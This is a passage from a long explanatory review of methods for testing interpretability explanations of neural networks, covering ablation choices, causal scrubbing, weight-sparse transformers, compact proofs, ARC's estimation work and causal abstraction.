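The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads, with separate treatment for each token position. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other ablation methods. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score, and the median went well over 100% when they treated token positions separately. This version best matches how Wang and colleagues had described their circuit. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Resampling instead of taking the mean lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the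 wrong name.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

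The same problem appeared in two other published circuits. For the circuit that completes a computer program's documentation, the score for ablated connections was much higher with mean ablation than with resampling. For the circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, the score dropped to zero with resampling. The zero score doesn't refute the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the complete circuit.

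These differences matter more because the methods don't always rank circuits in the same order, whereas the different baselines for loss recovered do. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, compiled directly from a known program. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so a circuit can leave out the connection without changing the output, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the connection.

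Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. The methods seemed to make mistakes, but they used resampling, or approximations of it, rather than zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. Neither circuit is wrong, because whether tracking position is part of the task depends on what the researcher wants explained. Researchers often decide this without noticing when they choose an ablation.

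Later studies also produced scores that are hard to interpret. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences. A score of 1 would mean that the circuit matched the model, but one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m scored 3.48, and one in a Gemma model scored 0.07. Including more features moved the Pythia scores towards 1, though not steadily. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tries to improve on single scores with statistical tests of whether a circuit has the properties researchers attribute to it. It also reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Standardised tests make results easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose what to ablate and what to replace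 it with.

### Letting the hypothesis choose the ablations

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, takes much of this choice away from the researcher. The researcher has to state an explanation precisely enough that it determines which activations can be swapped without affecting the behaviour. An algorithm then makes as many of those swaps as it can.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is a small graph that matches each step of the explanation to a part of the network. Under this hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D computes whether at least one of these is true. Part C also feeds into D but is assumed to be irrelevant.

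Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), so that D should be "true". The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. It picks another input for which D should also be "true", such as (1, 9, 2). For this input, A should be "false" and B should be "true".
2. It takes A's activation from an input whose first number is 3 or less, and B's from an input whose second number is greater than 3. It also resamples the numbers that shouldn't matter to each part, such as the second and third numbers for A.
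3. It takes C's activation from any input at all.
4. It computes D from these mixed activations, runs the rest of the network, and records the loss.

The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before, even though its activations now come from several unrelated inputs. Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

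They first tried it on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They had already studied this model and believed that its output depended mostly on three attention heads. Two of the heads checked that the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third checked that no parenthesis closed before it opened. The hypothesis scored 88% when they added details about how the first two heads worked, 84% when they added details about the third instead, and 72% when they added both.

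The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, and so has more chances to fail. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is, and an explanation that scores 72% may be more informative than one that scores 88%. A copy of the whole network gets a perfect score here too, because the only swaps it permits are harmless.

The second test case was induction, a simple way for a language model to continue repeated text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding other routes for information, and treating three earlier heads as special cases.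 The 35% is good evidence that the standard account left out a lot. The 86% is harder to assess because adding routes exempts more of the network from swaps, which tends to raise the score.

Redwood Research lists several limits of the method. The method swaps activations only when the hypothesis treats two inputs as exactly equal, which is awkward for a feature that varies continuously. It can't test a property that only one input in the dataset has. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so a detector for one can be mistaken for a detector for the other. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is correct, since the hypothesis may leave out something that would have hurt its score.

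Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote in the comments that he still thought it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he saw its main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He said few others had adopted the method because it is tiresome to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field puts little effort into checking whether explanations are faithful. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and advised judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks instead. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up well under the test. The two views are compatible, since these networks are toys in Shlegeris's sense.

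### Training a network to have small circuits

Perhaps ordinary networks are too tangled for strict tests, and the answer is to train tidier ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

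To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Pruning is an optimisation that learns an on-off switch for every node, meaning every neuron, attention channel, or point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. It minimises the task loss and the number of active nodes together, and fixes each switched-off node at its average activation over the whole training distribution.

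The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

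An attention head usually finds what to copy by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In this circuit, the query seemed to be constant, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed number on all text. This raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did. The result supports the simpler description, although it doesn't show that the query is exactly constant.

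On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. The circuits were sufficient, because the models could still do the tasks when everything else was ablated. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits fully by hand, taking about a day for each. They had chosen these three because they seemed simple, and circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes that did several jobs.

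Gao and colleagues' test of sufficiency is harder to pass than the one for the name circuit because they inserted averages over all the training data, which remove most of the task's context. The name circuit test used averages over similar sentences, which preserve it. Gao and colleagues' test also detects parts of the model that activation patching misses. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never changes the name, and the parts that copy it look irrelevant.

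Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test, mean ablation, is weaker than full causal scrubbing. Under causal scrubbing, a circuit should still work when the nodes that the explanation treats as irrelevant are set to any values they take on ordinary text, not just their averages. In early experiments, this requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. The circuit should also still work when an included node's value is swapped between any two inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent for that node. The circuits met this second requirement on some tasks but not on others. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it, so the test is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good.

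This defence is less convincing when an optimiser chooses what to ablate, because the optimiser can search for the rare combinations that help. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the size depended heavily on the method. Matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. The network had also been amplifying weak signals by rescaling its activations after pruning, and the circuits became much larger when he prevented this. His pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense version of the task. A commenter suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded nodes, so that their effects can't cancel out.

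Predicting a new failure is a different kind of evidence, because the pruning procedure did not optimise for it. One of the three hand-interpreted circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. In simplified terms, two opening brackets in 10 tokens and one in 5 both give an average of 0.2, so the circuit should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. When Gao and colleagues made the nested lists longer, the full, unpruned model began to close them wrongly, as this explanation predicted. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

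*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models. The main limitation of the approach is that it depends on sparse models. Gao and colleagues explained models they had trained for the purpose, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect to build a frontier model this way.

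The researchers made a first attempt to apply the method to an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer model and a hand-picked node, so they show that the translation can work, but not how much of a dense model it could explain.

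## Can an explanation be turned into a proof?

Ablation tests an explanation only on the inputs and interventions that someone has chosen. A proof avoids this limit, but a proof that checks every input, as with the pentagon network, explains nothing and takes too long for larger networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes the proof shorter. They consider an explanation good if it leads to a short proof of a tight lower bound on the network's accuracy (one close to the true accuracy).

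### How an explanation shortens a proof

Each of these proofs has two parts. First, the researchers write a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and they prove that for any network of the same design, this number is never higher than that network's true accuracy. Then they run the program on a particular network. If it returns 95%, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The run is far longer than the mathematical argument, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

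Researchers use the explanation to decide which shortcuts to put in the program. If the explanation is wrong, the program still returns a valid bound, but probably a low one, because it uses the worst case for everything the shortcuts skip. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Unlike mean or resample ablation, it accounts for the most damaging values the unexplained parts could take.

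A proof must be judged on both its length and the tightness of its bound. A program that always returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy is short and never wrong, but useless. Another program can return the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, Gross points out that existing tests of faithfulness would give "I ran the model" a perfect score as an explanation. Counting operations penalises this explanation, much as description length penalises an SAE with one latent per data point.

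### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a task called max-of-K, in which a model reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 small transformers with K = 4, each from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to check by brute force.

The transformers have one attention head and no MLP, so only three things affect the answer. These are how much attention the head pays to each number, what it outputs for the numbers it attends to, and a direct contribution from the last number that bypasses the head. Apart from small effects of position, each of these is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The researchers studied one model closely, then confirmed with summary statistics that the others work the same way:

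- Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Each step up multiplies it by about 3.4. If the input contains 62, 61 and two much smaller numbers, 62 gets about 77% of the attention and 61 gets nearly all the rest.
- The head copies what it attends to. A number raises its own output score more than any other number's score, except when it is below about 7.
- Position and the direct contribution hardly matter. Removing the effect of position on attention left the accuracy almost unchanged.

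The first shortcut works because the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is right whenever the smaller numbers in the middle are all the same, it is also right when they are mixed. For example, if it answers 62 for (62, 40, 40, 0), (62, 3, 3, 0) and all similar inputs, it will also answer 62 for (62, 40, 3, 0). So the program only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other. Since position hardly matters, the program can also assume the least favourable order instead of trying each one. This cuts the work from about 141 trillion operations to 34 million and gives a bound of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points are inputs that the model gets right but the program can't certify.

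The second shortcut avoids considering three numbers together. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, whatever the last number is, so the program can assume each has the most harmful output any of them could have. It also assumes the most harmful direct contribution any last number could make. This takes about 2 million operations, but the bound drops to 70.2%.

Without a further trick, the certified accuracy would be much lower, at 34.9%, because separate worst-case assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. If the largest number is odd, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. If it is even, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The total is always at least 9, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −1, which is impossible because the number can't be both odd and even. The trick is to move the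 second part's average, 10 or 0, into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the second is never below −1, and the bound is 9. This requires knowing which variables matter a lot and which hardly matter.

The table shows how the bound falls as the program skips more of the calculation. Gross and colleagues rounded the operation counts to the nearest power of two, and each bound is an average over the 151 models.

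| What the program does | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Considers three numbers at a time and assumes the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Considers two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replaces the attention table with a single pattern based on size | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also bounds the error of that pattern without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

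Replacing the attention table doesn't save any operations in a model this small. It makes the attention calculation grow more slowly as the range of numbers increases, but the program still has to multiply out the full output table.

The shortcuts help most with longer inputs. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The program that processes three numbers at a time certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

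### Do shorter proofs show more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measured how much of a model a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. For brute force, this is about a billion, because each of the 16.8 million inputs has 64 output scores. It is about 16,000 for the three-number program and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones.

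Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs left fewer values unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right. One hundred of the strategies are variants of the two-number program and differ little in proof length or in the number of unexplained values, so much of the range comes from the other two. The correlation is also partly built in, because a program that checks fewer combinations of numbers leaves fewer values to look up and does less arithmetic.

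A second comparison holds the length of the proof fixed. Some of the programs treat attention as a single pattern based on size, which is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others. The bounds were tighter for the models where it was more accurate. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, differences in this accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This comparison is better evidence that the bound measures how faithful an explanation is, because the same program gave different results on models that fit the explanation to different degrees.

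*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by the qualities of a good explanation, credits compact proofs with directly rewarding accuracy and simplicity. Compact proofs also show where understanding is missing. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the output table with little computation, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. But failing to find a short proof is weak evidence that none exists, since someone more ingenious might find one. Gross and colleagues also admit that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

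### Unstructured noise

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that fits no pattern. Small errors with no structure tend to cancel. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 100, unless it can show why this doesn't happen.

Gross reports that once the main pattern is removed from the attention table, the leftover scores within any row differ by at most 1.85. This is harmless because increasing a number by one changes its score by about 7 on the same scale. But showing that the leftovers are this small requires multiplying out the four matrices that produce the table, which a shorter proof tries to avoid. Bounding each matrix separately and multiplying the bounds gives 43, which is enough for the head to score a number above one that is six larger. A calculation that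 takes even less computation gives 2,732, which is more than the entire difference between the scores for 0 and 63. The best method Gross had found that takes about as much computation as bounding each matrix separately gave 5.67.

This happened in a model with a single layer, and errors can compound with each extra layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, even a correct and useful explanation of a deep network may never lead to a good bound. One could say such an explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why the errors cancel, but Gross asks whether anyone wants the noise explained. A biologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without explaining why the random motion of its molecules averages out. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace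 worst-case guarantees with ones that hold in typical cases.

### Narrower guarantees for larger networks

Other researchers still prove worst-case guarantees, but for narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) certifies that a given circuit in a vision model remains faithful when the input changes slightly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the problem that the circuit a researcher finds may change with the examples used to find it.

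Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar methods to SAEs and transcoders for language models. They start from the fact that rewording a sentence can change which latents are active. They compared the 20 most active latents before and after rewording and measured the overlap as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap was 0.37 for a GPT-2 SAE and 0.78 for a Gemma 2 SAE. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to 0.13 and 0.54.

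The language model may itself respond differently to the new wording, so low overlap isn't necessarily the SAE's fault. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements. In the paper's most striking example, a request about how to "culture a sample", all the biology latents disappear from the eight most active after "someone" becomes "somebody". But Ladner and Althoff found this result by searching the region of activations spanned by such rewordings, so it may not correspond to any real sentence.

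The paper's one formal result is that a certain algorithm can be trusted. Despite the paper's title, this result doesn't show that mechanistic interpretability is impossible, or even hard. The algorithm takes one layer of a particular trained model, an SAE or transcoder for that layer, and a box, meaning a range of allowed values for each number in the activation. If it reports an error of at most δ, then no number in the output of the SAE or transcoder differs from the correct value by more than δ anywhere in the box. This guarantee covers the worst case within the box, but it doesn't extend to trained networks in general. The algorithm may also fail to confirm a bound that is true. Ladner and Althoff used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to check the steps they had added to an existing method.

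The method encloses each curved or bent function between two parallel lines. For example, if the input to a ReLU is between −1 and 1, its output is always between x/2 and x/2 + ½. Straight lines are easy to follow through the rest of the calculation, so the algorithm can bound the final error without testing individual points. However, the region between the lines includes outputs the function never produces, which can make the error bound larger than necessary.

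For GPT-2's SAEs, the certified error was below 1 at layer 1 but much larger in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors in later layers, so the method's conservative bounds don't explain the increase. Retraining one SAE with the certified error as part of its loss reduced that error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 latents that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

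An attempt to extend the guarantee to a whole language model failed. The possible outputs of each block of layers must fit inside the box for the next block, and at layer 6 the box was about five times too small. The guarantee also does not cover what the latents mean. An SAE that copied its input exactly would have zero error even if every label on its latents were wrong.

### What the hardness results cover

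Ladner and Althoff cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying such properties of neural networks is NP-hard. This limits how much better algorithms can help, because no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Practical verifiers therefore use methods that sometimes fail to confirm a true statement.

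Finding circuits is also hard. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) both cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham for the claim that an exact search for the smallest circuit is intractable. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, but the number of candidates alone doesn't make a search hard. A satnav, for example, finds the shortest route without trying every one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* partly avoids the problem by giving each connection a degree of importance instead of deciding whether it is in or out.

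Worst-case results like these rule out a fast method that works on every network, but trained networks might be much easier than the hardest ones. Short proofs could certify most of the accuracy of the max-of-K models. Nobody yet knows whether they could do the same for language models.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, now uses a standard that doesn't require a guarantee. ARC judges an explanation by how well it helps to estimate a network's average behaviour, such as how often the network makes a certain mistake. It compares this estimate with one from random sampling, which runs the network on randomly chosen inputs and averages the results. An explanation is good enough if an algorithm that uses it is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025)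 introduced the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that such an algorithm always exists. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

This standard is weaker than proof, which helps with noise. We can assume that unexplained errors cancel, as random errors usually do, and the estimate can occasionally be wrong. The standard is still demanding because sampling works on any network, even one that nobody understands.

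Calculating a neuron's average output from its weights and input distribution can be more efficient than sampling. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8, then applies a ReLU. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the weighted sum does too, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Getting within about 1% of this by sampling would take more than 20,000 inputs.

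Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this kind of calculation to whole networks. After the first ReLU the activations no longer follow a bell curve, so the algorithm tracks their averages, how they vary together, and finer corrections for the departure from a bell curve, called higher-order cumulants. It calculates how each layer's weights change these quantities, without running the network on any input. They proved that for networks of fixed depth, and for sufficiently small errors, the algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. Their proof assumes polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, though they believe it could be extended.

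Their experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, versions that included fourth-order corrections began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor operations that barely affect the count take up most of the running time.

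The advantage was greatest for rare events, which matter most to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Sampling gives no useful estimate of an event's probability if the event never occurs in the sample. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a typical error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual aim of estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure from what the model has learned, then training the model to reduce that chance, even if nobody has ever seen such a failure.

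All these networks had random weights, so there was no learned algorithm to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result part of the "base case", by analogy with a mathematical proof that starts from the simplest case and builds up. Training is the difficult part because it selects weights that work together, and an algorithm that treats them as random will miss this. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their method's guarantees don't hold once a network is partly trained. For trained networks, they expect to need a record of how training selected the weights.

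The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied small trained networks, where progress is slower. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC writes in *AlgZoo* that the field is not close to fully understanding these models, and that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can do it for models with billions. Full understanding is a high standard, and partial explanations of much larger models may still be useful. But the matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for any trained network, and researchers can't yet apply it to most of the *AlgZoo* models.

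### Does anyone need to read the proof?

To certify a max-of-K model at about 95%, a person can check the mathematical argument and trust a computer to do the 34 million operations of arithmetic. People also wrote this argument, starting from an explanation they understood. But Gross is partly motivated by wanting to trust explanations that AI systems find automatically, and those might lead to arguments that no person could follow. If a reliable program checked every step of such an argument, the bounds would be just as certain.

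In *Competing with sampling*, ARC treats an explanation as something written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. ARC accepts that the explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for.

Even in max-of-K, someone can have a proof about the model without understanding it. The certificate shows that the model is right on at least about 95% of inputs, but not which inputs it might get wrong. Someone who knows that the head copies unreliably below 7 would test (3, 2, 1, 0) first, and would know which part of the model to fix if it failed. The certificate may be enough to decide whether to use the model, but it's little help in predicting or fixing its mistakes.

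People do have to understand the statement being proved to know what the proof guarantees. "Right on at least 95% of inputs" is clear because everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest. It is less clear what a safety auditor should conclude when every number in an SAE's output is within 1 of its correct value. Wu and colleagues' approach likewise needs a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as a good output. They give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as examples where such a description is available, but nobody has written one for conversations with a language model.

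## Can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

Most explanations of language models come with test scores instead of proofs, and those scores can mislead in two ways. Several explanations that contradict each other can pass the same test, so the criteria don't single one out, which is a failure of identifiability. An explanation can also pass on a network that doesn't contain the mechanism it describes, which is a false positive. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the other.

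### Many explanations of one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so they used tiny networks trained on logical functions. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. An explanation has to name the simpler logic gates (such as AND, OR and NOT) that the network combines to get XOR, and the neurons that carry them out.

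They first tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a gate that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates under intervention. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their gates to neurons.

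A neuron in another of their XOR networks can be labelled in more than one way. Its activation takes three levels, so treating it as a gate means choosing a threshold between off and on.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Gate value, threshold 0.777 | Gate value, threshold 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | Below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off | Between 0.777 and 0.987 | 1 | 0 |
| Only one on | Above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

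The neuron in the table detects that the inputs aren't both on if we use the lower threshold, but already computes XOR if we use the higher one. In one explanation that uses the lower threshold, the final neuron computes XOR by inverting a neighbouring neuron that detects equal inputs. In one that uses the higher threshold, the final neuron copies the neuron in the table. Both explanations fit every activation in the circuit, and so do 22 others.

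Some of these 24 explanations differ only in whether a neuron computes OR or copies the first of its two inputs. Those gates give different results only when the first input is off and the second is on, which never happens in this circuit. The totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations, but whether the network copies one neuron or inverts another is a real disagreement about how it works.

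Testing by intervention removes many more candidates. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 ways of building XOR within a fixed depth, and only four passed. That is still too many for identifiability, which requires exactly one explanation. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

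Nobody knows how far this applies to language models. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, with a clear decline up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model does many things at once, so it might have fewer explanations than its size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

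### Accepting several explanations

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same moving object with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same motion. Méloux and colleagues suggest judging explanations of networks by whether they help people predict or control the network. By that standard, several explanations could be equally good.

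Accepting several explanations deals with non-identifiability when they agree on everything the user cares about. In the XOR network, either account of the final neuron is enough to predict the output. But a user who wants to disable XOR by changing a single neuron would choose a different neuron depending on the account, and at least one of those choices could have no effect. The obvious next step is to run an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results. Accepting several explanations also does nothing about false positives, since a claim about a mechanism that isn't there is still false even if other claims pass the tests too.

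Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in testing an explanation against many criteria instead of one, and in stricter causal requirements that draw on causal abstraction, the theory behind the intervention test they used.

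### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. Take Wang and colleagues' task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple algorithm for it has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. If the giver was second, the algorithm outputs the first name, and if the giver was first, it outputs the second name. The test has three steps:

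1. Run the algorithm on the sentence about Mary and John, but set the inner variable to the value it has for another sentence, "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave a ball to". The variable changes from "second" to "first", so the output changes from "Mary" to "John".
2. Run the network on the sentence about Mary and John, but replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from the sentence about Anna and Paul.
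3. Check whether the network now outputs "John" too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Causal scrubbing also swaps activations between inputs, but its hypothesis specifies in advance where each variable is in the network. With interchange interventions, researchers often train a map to find the variables. The map converts the activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. The researchers swap some entries of that list, and the map's inverse turns the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's.

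The choice of map involves an assumption about how the network stores information. If the map leaves the activations as they are, each variable must be stored in its own neurons. If the map is linear, a variable can be spread over many neurons but must be stored along fixed directions. A non-linear map allows almost any arrangement.

### A map that does the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, this test is too easy to mean anything. Under certain conditions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The map can work roughly like this:

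1. If every sentence produces a different activation, the map can identify the sentence from the activation, as if it were using a lookup table. It writes the giver's position in one slot of its list and the identity of the whole sentence in the other slots.
2. After the swap, the list contradicts itself. The first slot now holds "first", but the other slots still identify a sentence in which the second person is the giver. No real sentence produces this combination.
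3. Since the combination never occurs in normal use, the map's inverse can turn it into any unused activation. The map can therefore choose one that makes the network output "John".

The network passes the test even if it never represents the giver's position, because the map computes the answer and then finds an activation that produces it.

The theorem holds under five conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. The network must already solve the task, and it must have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. No layer can give two inputs the same activation, and each layer must have activations that lead to every possible output. These last two conditions aren't guaranteed for every network, but Sutter and colleagues argue that they hold approximately in practice. For networks that meet all five conditions, an unrestricted test can't distinguish the algorithm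 a network uses from any other algorithm for the same task, so it fails at identifiability and produces false positives.

Their experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task at all. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for an algorithm like the one above. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models with random starting weights with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training, but the algorithm could still be matched to them less accurately than before training.

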